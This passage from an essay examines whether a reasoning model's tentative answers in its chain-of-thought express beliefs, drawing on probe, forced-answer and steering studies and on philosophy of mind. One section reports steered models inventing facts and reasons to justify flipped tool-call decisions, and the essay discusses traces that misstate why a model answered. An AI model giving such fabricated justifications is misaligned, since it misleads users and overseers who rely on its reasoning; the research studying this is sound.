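This preference matched the model's verdict even when the verdict was wrong, so it wasn't simply a measure of the truth. But Zhang and colleagues say that δ doesn't measure belief in general, since it depends on the exact words used for each verdict. They also define settling in retrospect, as the point after which the preference didn't flip again, and nothing marked the preference as final at the time.

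*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a small study, suggests that the answer a model would give can change late. Jo told Qwen3-8B that the car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. Jo then used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Jo could examine six runs in which the model recommended driving, and in five of them the oracle's output just before the recommendation was "walk".

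If the oracle was right, the model leaned towards walking until very late and then switched to driving. But the oracle was unreliable, and it output "drive" in only three of those six runs even when it had the activations for the recommendation itself. In the runs that recommended walking, it identified the recommendation in 11 of 16 cases when Jo asked "walk or drive?", and in 2 of 16 when Jo asked an open-ended question about what the answer would be.

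### Reasons for a decision that someone else flipped

In *Therefore I am. I Think* (April 2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues studied whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide to call a software tool before they reason about it. A probe could predict the decision accurately before the first word of reasoning, though its accuracy dipped early in the trace and then recovered.

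They then steered the models along the direction that separated calling a tool from not calling one. At the strongest setting, this flipped 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they steered toward or away from calling a tool. Steering along an unrelated direction flipped none.

In one case, a user asked the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it also noted that the tool didn't match the request, but then wrote "Wait", suggested that the volume tool might be what the user wanted, and set the volume to 100.

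Such rationalising was common when the push was towards calling a tool. Two language models judged how the reasoning had changed, and for Qwen3-4B on one benchmark they agreed on 58 flipped decisions. In 53 of these, the reasoning invented facts, settings or wishes that were not in the request. When the push was away from calling a tool, the usual effect was longer hesitation. Cox and colleagues found similar failures in their small models. One steered trace supported its answer with the claim that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and others drew conclusions that didn't follow from their true premises.

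These results matter for the fourth condition, that the change must come about for reasons or through reconsideration. Steering, like the bump on the head, changes a decision without either, but the steered model also gives an argument for the new decision. On its own, the "Baby Shark" trace would look like a model reconsidering and changing its mind. So a sentence like line 4 can't establish by itself that the overlap produced the 40.

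The experiments don't show that models ordinarily invent their reasons. In both studies the intervention continued while the model was writing, so it could have altered the reasoning directly as well as the decision behind it. When Cox and colleagues repeated their steering on a model trained to reason, the steering rarely flipped the answer. The overlap in line 4 is also a more credible cause of the answer 40 because, unlike most of the invented reasons, it is true and sufficient to justify the answer.

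### What a cut can create

There is some evidence that cutting a trace short can create the answer the model then gives. *OS-Pruner* (2026), which develops a method for shortening traces, includes a test that ended the reasoning early and let the model write its answer freely. Some models continued reasoning in the space for the answer. In one problem about multiplying polynomials, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had only restated the method before the cut. It had no answer yet, but the usual prompt, which ends with an open bracket to be filled with a number, would have made it produce one.

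Forced answers can also depend too much on the most recent text in the trace. Boppana and colleagues found that in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, while the probe did not. They suggest that the model may be relying too heavily on the step it is currently working through. If the trace is cut while the model is considering option C, the model might then answer C, even if it would have rejected C two sentences later.

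In the example, a cut after line 2 would therefore be more informative than the interruption test after line 3. The text up to line 2 contains 30 and 20 but not 50, so a model that answered 50 couldn't be copying it. If the forced answer was 50 after both line 2 and line 3, the written sentence would at least agree with an answer the model was already disposed to give.

### What a probe predicts

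A probe avoids the cut, but the one in *Reasoning Theater* learned to predict the final answer, which may differ from the answer the model favours at the time. A teacher who knows a class well might read a pupil's first three lines and predict that the pupil will end up with 40, because this pupil always eventually notices when they have counted something twice. The prediction would be good, but it wouldn't show that the pupil already favoured 40.

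When the probe gives an option 90%, that likewise measures how predictable the ending is from the activations. The model's own confidence is a different quantity, though it may be similar, since the probe's figures closely tracked the accuracy of forced answers. The "belief shifts" in the paper are strictly shifts in the probe's prediction.

The probe's predictions are most informative when they turn out to be wrong, because a perfect predictor of final answers would never shift. In the Python example, the probe gave 90% to B, which the model later dropped, even though the probe was trained only to predict the final answer. The activations must have pointed towards B at that stage. A probe that predicted 40 at line 3 of the example would be harder to interpret, because it might have detected either a present preference for 40 or signs that a correction was coming.

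Finding an answer early also doesn't show that the later text is unused. *Drop the Act* (2026), which trains models to write less after their answer is settled, distinguishes between whether the answer can already be recovered and whether the written steps caused the model's internal computation. A model might be able to give 40 after line 4 and still use line 5 to check it.

The measures are most convincing when they agree despite having different weaknesses. If the forced answer after line 2 was 50, the probe also indicated 50, and both changed to 40 when the overlap appeared, neither copying nor prediction would easily explain the whole pattern. Scalena and colleagues' mid-guesses show that confident forced answers sometimes change, but to count how often each of the four combinations occurs, a study would have to compare each written answer with a forced answer and a probe at the same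 point.

### Newer and stronger models

DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and the Qwen3 models date from 2025, and the main steering experiments of Cox and Esakkiraja and their colleagues used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. In November 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that written answers rarely change on newer competition problems either. But their models are also from 2025, and they did not compare the models' written answers with forced ones.

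The best current models are much more capable, which might change the results. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its traces, and found that the final answer to recall questions was generally readable earlier in larger models. If this continues, stronger models will settle more questions before they begin to write, and in a larger share of their traces, neither the written answer nor the answer the model would give will change. Changes of answer would then be concentrated in the problems that are still hard for them, where a model cut off early is also most likely to have no answer yet.

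## Does a written answer express any attitude at all?

The 50 in line 3 could be a value that the model writes down because a later step needs it, much as someone adding up a long bill might store a subtotal in a calculator's memory. Nobody asks whether the calculator believes the subtotal or only supposes it. If the 50 is similar, it expresses no attitude, and it would be wrong to describe it as belief, acceptance, supposition or any of the others.

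### The whiteboard

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) develop this idea with an analogy in *State over Tokens*. You are alone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, you have time to read the board and add one word before you forget everything that has happened since you came in. To make progress, you would have to write intermediate results on the board. You might do several sums in your head and write down only the last result, or use abbreviations that no one else would understand.

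A language model works under a similar constraint. Its text grows by the rule

S_(k+1) = S_k ⊕ M(S_k),

where S_k is the text after k steps (S_0 is the user's question), M is the model, and ⊕ joins the new token to the end. If S_k ends with "30 + 20 =", M may return "50", and the next input then ends with "30 + 20 = 50". Apart from the random numbers used in sampling, M receives nothing else. Models do keep some earlier calculations to save time, but these hold nothing that the model couldn't work out again from the text. Computer scientists call the information that a process carries from one step to the next its state, which explains the title.

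A state has to make the next step possible, but it doesn't have to record how the process reached it. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems. A program takes the numbers so far and appends the next, giving 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It finds each new number by multiplying pairs from opposite ends of the list and adding the results:

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1.

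The program needs the 14 to reach 42, but the list doesn't show any of these multiplications. A program that worked out two numbers at a time and wrote down only the second would show even less of its calculation, listing just 1, 5 and 42.

The written numbers may not mean what they seem to. Another program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each step it subtracts 10 from every number on the list, calculates the next number and adds 10 to it. At the end it subtracts 10 from 52 and reports 42.

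The usual way of reading a trace would give wrong results for a model with this habit. On the small problem, the model would write 40 for the multiples of 2, 30 for the multiples of 3 and "So the answer is 60". After allowing for the overlap, it would write "So the answer is 50", and then give 40 as its final answer. A reader would count two changes of answer, although the stored value had changed only once, from 50 to 40. Levy and colleagues suggest that words could work this way too, so that "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something unrelated to reconsidering.

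### Text that helps without making sense

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes evidence that a trace can improve a model's answers without being meaningful. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then gave the right solution. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could substitute for readable reasoning. In a 2025 study of open reasoning models, between 30% and 60% of the steps had hardly any effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

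Kambhampati compares the trace to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter. He and his colleagues complain that calling these tokens "thoughts" misleads researchers about how the models work, and in a 2026 position paper they ask people to stop. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976 about programmers who gave the main loop of a program a name like UNDERSTAND. He advised them to call it G0034 and then try to convince someone that it implements some part of understanding. "Tentative answer" could mislead in the same way if readers took "tentative" to imply hesitation and not just to describe where the answer comes in the trace.

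Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would, and that one well-known set of sceptical results came from a quirk of models that are now obsolete. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the leading companies don't publish their models' raw traces.

The results show that text can help even when it doesn't make sense, but not that sensible text is meaningless to the model that writes it. When Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers earlier in a trace, the final answer often changed too, which would be surprising if those numbers were meaningless to the model.

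### Notes are about things too

A nurse who writes "two tablets at nine" on a chart is storing information for the next nurse, and the note is also about the tablets. So a written 50 can carry a process forward and still be about the answer. Similarly, the person at the whiteboard presumably believes what they write for the ten seconds before they forget it, and forgetting it doesn't mean they never believed it.

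The analogy also exaggerates how much a model forgets. As Levy and colleagues themselves say, the model's internal states at each earlier position are the same whenever it recomputes them. It is as if the person returned to the board and repeated every earlier thought, in order, before adding a word. Whatever state went with line 3 is therefore available when the model writes line 4.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, it does nothing else. It would be a similar mistake to argue that because the 50 is a stored value, it is nothing more. A pupil's belief that the answer is 50 is also a state that makes later steps possible.

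The shifted Catalan numbers show that a model could use a private code, but not that any model does. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on ordinary text may incline models to use words with their ordinary meanings, since a code would take extra computation. A simple test for numerals is to have a person write the first two lines of the trace and let the model continue. A model whose code added 10 to every number would read 30 and 20 as 20 and 10, add them to get 30, and write 40. A model that writes 50 is reading the numerals as we do.

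Levy and colleagues mainly argue that traces don't explain how a model reached its answer. They may well be right, but that leaves open whether a written answer expresses an attitude, since a pupil who writes "50" can believe it without explaining how they got it.

### What would make it a belief?

Being about something isn't enough for belief, though. A spreadsheet cell marked "Total" is about a total, but the spreadsheet doesn't believe anything. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues make the same point in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), using the examples of a dictionary and animal tracks in snow. We can learn about the local wildlife from the tracks even though the snow has no knowledge of it.

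They hold that a state is a belief only if truth is the standard it has to meet, the first mark of belief set out earlier. Developers first train a model to predict text, and at that stage its internal states function properly if they help with prediction, even if they are false. Later training that rewards truthful answers can change the function of some states, which might then be beliefs.

This is a problem for line 3 in particular. In the plain version of reasoning-model training, only the final answer affects the reward. A false 50 that leads the model to look for an overlap has done what the training favoured. By this standard, the final 40 is a better candidate for belief than the 50, and line 3 looks more like one of Palmira's hypotheses, which can be false and still serve their purpose.

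But it may be a mistake to rely so heavily on what the training rewards. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that evolution favoured reproduction, not truth, and that people nonetheless keep track of the truth in many matters. A model might do the same because it helps to get final answers right. They propose looking inside the model for some way of marking sentences as true or false, and they set four requirements that such a marking should meet, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

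- accuracy: the sentences marked as true are mostly true, in areas where we would expect the model to know;
- coherence: the marks fit together logically and don't depend on how someone phrases a sentence;
- uniformity: the model marks sentences in the same way whatever the subject;
- use: the model relies on the marks in working out what to write.

A state that lasts a few sentences could meet these requirements, because they apply to the whole system of marking, not to each mark. One false answer doesn't make the system inaccurate. To be coherent, a model that marked "the answer is 50" as true should also mark "10 numbers are divisible by neither" as true, and should revise both when it detects the overlap.

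Herrmann and Levinstein imagine testing for use by pushing the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then stopped recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it had been relying on that mark. An experimenter could do the same to "the answer is 50" after line 3 and see whether the model became more likely to look for a mistake.

We usually expect a person's beliefs to last from one day to the next. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any such requirement applies to models, though they suggest that new information shouldn't generally dislodge a belief within a single run. A tentative answer of 50 would do badly by this standard if the model dropped it as soon as it wrote another sentence, but not if the model kept it until finding a fault in it.

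In practice, the marks are hard to find. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. When they added sentences containing "not" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so what the probes had detected wasn't a general mark of truth.

### From "yes" to a degree of confidence

Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something from the probabilities it gives to its next words. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probability of every reply that assents ("yes", "sure") and of every reply that dissents. The model's credence, or degree of belief, is then

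cr(p) = assent / (assent + dissent).

If a model were asked about the answer 50 after line 3 and gave a probability of 36% to assenting, 24% to dissenting and the rest to other replies, its credence in that answer would be 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24), or 60%. The formula does not require the state to last. An experimenter could apply it after every sentence, and the value for 50 could rise at line 3 and fall sharply at line 4.

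The formula doesn't guarantee that a model's credences fit together. A model might get 60% for "the answer is 50" and 60% for "the answer is 40". Hofweber and colleagues would consider this irrational only in a model that aims at truth, for instance because later training rewarded truthful answers. They think a model trained only to predict text has credences too, but see no reason why those should fit together. They don't think that rules for revising beliefs over time apply to current models yet, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model. Line 4 would be an obvious candidate, but they discuss changes that developers make to a model by further training or editing, not corrections that a model writes for itself.

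Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, reject a formula of the same form because it ignores replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the question. Suppose that a model gives 9% to "yes", 1% to "no" and 90% to "unsure". The formula counts only "yes" and "no", so it puts the model's credence in "yes" at 90%, although the model would nearly always answer "unsure". Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged replies so that they can ask separately whether a model's hedges match its confidence. That aim is reasonable, but a credence of 90% is still hard to accept here. Keeling and Street add that the probabilities can change with the wording of the question.

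Another method is to ask many times and count the answers. Here the results depend partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how far sampling favours the likeliest tokens. A model first computes a score x for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ e^(x_i/T),

where T is the temperature and the sum covers all the tokens. The table shows what this does to the invented model from the discussion of guessing, treating each answer as one token.

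| Answer | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 45% | 35% |
| 40 | 28% | 30% | 28% |
| 30 | 7% | 15% | 20% |
| 60 | 3% | 10% | 16% |

Changing the sampling temperature, T, changes the probability that a model writes "50", but it doesn't make the model any surer that the answer is 50. Keeling and Street accept that T = 1, the usual value in training, may be the natural choice, but they say nobody has explained why even that probability of a word should match a degree of belief in a proposition. They think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive.

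The same doubt applies to Scalena and colleagues' confidence figures. Each is the probability of an answer after a fixed phrase that doesn't allow "unsure" as an answer. The 0.69 average for wrong mid-trace answers may therefore measure how readily the model wrote a number when it had to write one.

Any attitude the model has at that point can be measured even if it lasts only briefly because, unlike with a pupil, an experimenter can restart the model from the end of line 3 a hundred times and ask a different question each time.

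### Going to have a look

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) ties belief to behaviour. The claim is about when the word is appropriate, not what models ultimately are. On this account, "belief" applies most naturally when someone finds something out and then acts or speaks differently. For example, a person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look in and report back.

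A network that only computes the probability of the next token is too passive to be described as having beliefs. A chatbot is a better candidate, and people naturally say, loosely, that it "thinks" something, but Shanahan would still add caveats. These caveats become less necessary as developers let a system see, run programs or control a robot.

A belief doesn't have to last long. A person can believe for two seconds that the pot is full. The criterion is whether the system changes what it does in response to what it finds, and a model that writes out the numbers from 1 to 6, counts four and drops its answer of 50 does something of the kind. It has only looked at its own text, but a pupil wouldn't need to look at anything else to solve this problem. Shanahan's caveats therefore seem to matter more for claims about whether a pot is full than for claims about multiples of 2 and 3.

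### The number, the proposition and the attitude

Suppose researchers looked inside a model at line 3 and found the number 50. They wouldn't know from that alone what the model was representing. It could be the true claim that the two lists have 50 entries between them, or the false claim that 50 numbers are divisible by 2 or 3. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

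Identifying the whole proposition does not identify the attitude taken towards it. Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term goal for researchers, meaning a running list of a system's attitudes and what they are directed at. An entry from a game of chess might record a goal of winning and a judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that a certain move will win. For line 3, the log would need to record whether the system judges or supposes that the answer is 50. A list of propositions alone would be the same in both cases.

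Most probes don't show whether the model uses the information they detect. To find that out, researchers have to interfere with the model. In one study that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

Intervening on the model isn't always enough to identify the attitude either. If an experimenter changed the model's internal representation of 50 to 47, the model might go on to say that 13 numbers are left over, whether it believed the answer was 47 or was only supposing it. The difference should appear outside the argument, in whether the model submits 47 or relies on it for an unrelated purpose. Researchers would therefore need to find the proposition inside the model and trace its effects beyond the argument.

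Reasoning traces can't replace examining a model's internals, because they leave things out and sometimes contain wrong explanations of why the model gave its answer. Chalmers notes that a trace can still look like a ready-made thought log, since it is written in sentences and sometimes includes words that mark the attitude ("suppose", "I'm fairly sure").

Chalmers defines attitudes broadly enough that a system can have them without having a mind, so asking which attitude a written answer expresses isn't pointless even if a model has no mind. A thermostat has attitudes in this sense because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. In the same sense, line 3 could express something like belief. Belief, acceptance, supposition and hypothesis would still be different readings of the line, because each predicts different effects.

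### Is line 4 a reason?

A change of mind must happen for reasons or through reconsideration, and some philosophers doubt that anything in a language model is a response to reasons. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that if these models think at all, they probably only associate. Unlike inferences, associations change through repeated experience or reward and punishment rather than in response to reasons. Someone who has been sick after eating lutefisk will feel queasy at the smell of it, and telling them that the fish had been poisoned won't stop the queasiness.

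Gottlieb and colleagues then discuss the ways of changing what a model does. Further training on text weakens some links by presenting one linked item without the other. Training on human ratings attaches something like reward or punishment to what the model writes. Adjusting the temperature doesn't act on any particular transition.

The remaining way is to tell the model something in conversation, which looks most like giving it a reason. They deny that it is, because a consideration can be somebody's reason only if that person believes it. They place a model's beliefs in its weights, the numbers fixed by training, which don't change while the model is writing.

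They don't discuss reasoning traces, but the argument would apply to line 4. The model couldn't come to believe that the lists overlap, so the overlap couldn't be its reason for writing 40. It also couldn't have come to believe at line 3 that the answer was 50.

This seems too strict about where beliefs can be. Chalmers distinguishes standing beliefs, which would be in the weights, from judgements active at a particular moment, which would be in the activations. A pupil's judgement that the answer is 50 lasts a few seconds and may never become a standing belief, but it can still be her reason for writing 50. Gottlieb and colleagues count such active judgements as thoughts, and they don't explain why one couldn't be a reason.

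They also accept that models pick up rules from a prompt in a way that doesn't look much like association. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. An experimenter could look for this in the trace by altering line 4. If the line said 12 numbers were in both lists and the model then wrote 38, it would be responding to the size of the overlap, since a fixed link from 50 to 40 would still produce 40.

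Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a bad inference is still an inference, so the mistake in line 3 is no reason to deny that the model inferred the answer from the two counts.

Their point about the weights does hold for the network as a whole. Its tendency to add the two lists while ignoring the overlap does not change after it writes line 5, and the next run may well start with 50 again. The diner who knows about the poison and still feels sick is a similar case. Within the run, though, the mistake has been corrected. Whether anyone has changed their mind depends on whether we mean the network or the run, and Gottlieb and colleagues set aside the distinction between a model and its instances.

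### Whose attitude would it be?

Suppose a model receives the small problem twice. One run produces the five lines of the example. The other lists the qualifying numbers, counts 40 and never mentions 50.

If the attitudes belong to the network, it is hard to say what its attitude to 50 is, since the same network produced both runs. The best answer may be a tendency, such as writing 50 first in 45 runs out of 100. That tendency is the same after line 5 as it was before line 1, so the network's attitude hasn't changed. Only further training could change it.

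If attitudes belong to the run, the absence of 50 from the second run doesn't count against a change of mind in the first, and lines 3 and 5 easily meet the same-subject condition because they belong to one continuous history. At most, the contrast suggests that the first run arrived at 50 partly by chance. It could still have given up 50 for a good reason.

A run is an odd subject, however, because under the update rule a model receives only the text so far. A run that wrote line 3 itself and a run into which an experimenter pasted the same line are therefore in exactly the same state from then on, and no probe applied after line 3 could distinguish them. If changing one's mind requires having adopted the earlier answer oneself, an experimenter can check whether a run did so only from a record of where the text came from.

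The attitudes might instead belong to a character. Shanahan mentions role play as a way of using words like "belief" for models without taking them literally. A teacher who writes out the five lines for a class, including the mistake, knows from the start that the answer is 40, so only the imaginary pupil changes their mind. A model could likewise be writing the working a person would produce, including a mistake where people often make one.

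Interrupting the model doesn't settle whether the run is separate from the character it plays, because an actor can stay in character when interrupted. If the model is forced to answer right after writing 50 and gives 40, that is evidence that they are separate, since the teacher would respond the same way. If the forced answer changes from 50 to 40 when the text does, there is less reason to separate them. The run is then the best candidate for a subject that changes its mind within a trace, because the change wouldn't involve the fixed network or the other runs.

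### Replacing a stored value

If line 3 expresses no attitude, the move to 40 only overwrites the earlier answer. It fails the first condition for a change of mind because there was no earlier stance to give up. Similarly, a spreadsheet doesn't change its mind when someone corrects a row and the total goes from 50 to 40, even though the new total is right and has a proper cause.

Even "overwriting" isn't quite accurate, because the update rule only adds to the text. The 50 stays where it was and can still affect what the model writes. A closer comparison is an accountant's ledger, where a correcting entry cancels an earlier one without erasing it.

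### When there may be no fact of the matter

Besides line 3 expressing a particular attitude or expressing none, a third possibility is that the model has some attitude to 50 but nothing determines which. Chalmers remarks that theories on which a state's content depends on how the system uses that state often leave "many indeterminacies". He is discussing what states represent, but the same could be true of attitudes if their functional roles define them.

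This is different from not knowing which attitude the answer expresses. Suppose an experimenter restarts a model a hundred times from the end of line 3. When it has to answer immediately, it nearly always gives 50. When asked how many numbers are divisible by neither 2 nor 3, it subtracts from 50 in half the restarts and counts from scratch in the other half. It relies on the 50 too often for a hypothesis but not often enough for a belief. A thousand more restarts would make these proportions more exact, but they wouldn't determine which attitude it was.

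People can be in this position too. Someone scribbles a total on an envelope just as the doorbell rings. If asked later whether they believed the total or only thought it looked about right, they may be unable to say, and there may be no fact about which it was.

Even if it is indeterminate which attitude the model had, it isn't always indeterminate whether the model changed its mind. If the attitude is indeterminate between a belief and a hypothesis, it is also indeterminate whether going from 50 to 40 was a change of mind, since dropping a belief can be one and dropping a hypothesis probably isn't. If the attitude is indeterminate between a hypothesis and one of Staffel's transitional attitudes, the model didn't change its mind, because in either case it hadn't made up its mind. If the attitude is indeterminate between believing the answer is 50 and accepting 50 for the task, it may be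 determinate that the model changed its mind but indeterminate whether it changed an opinion or a policy.
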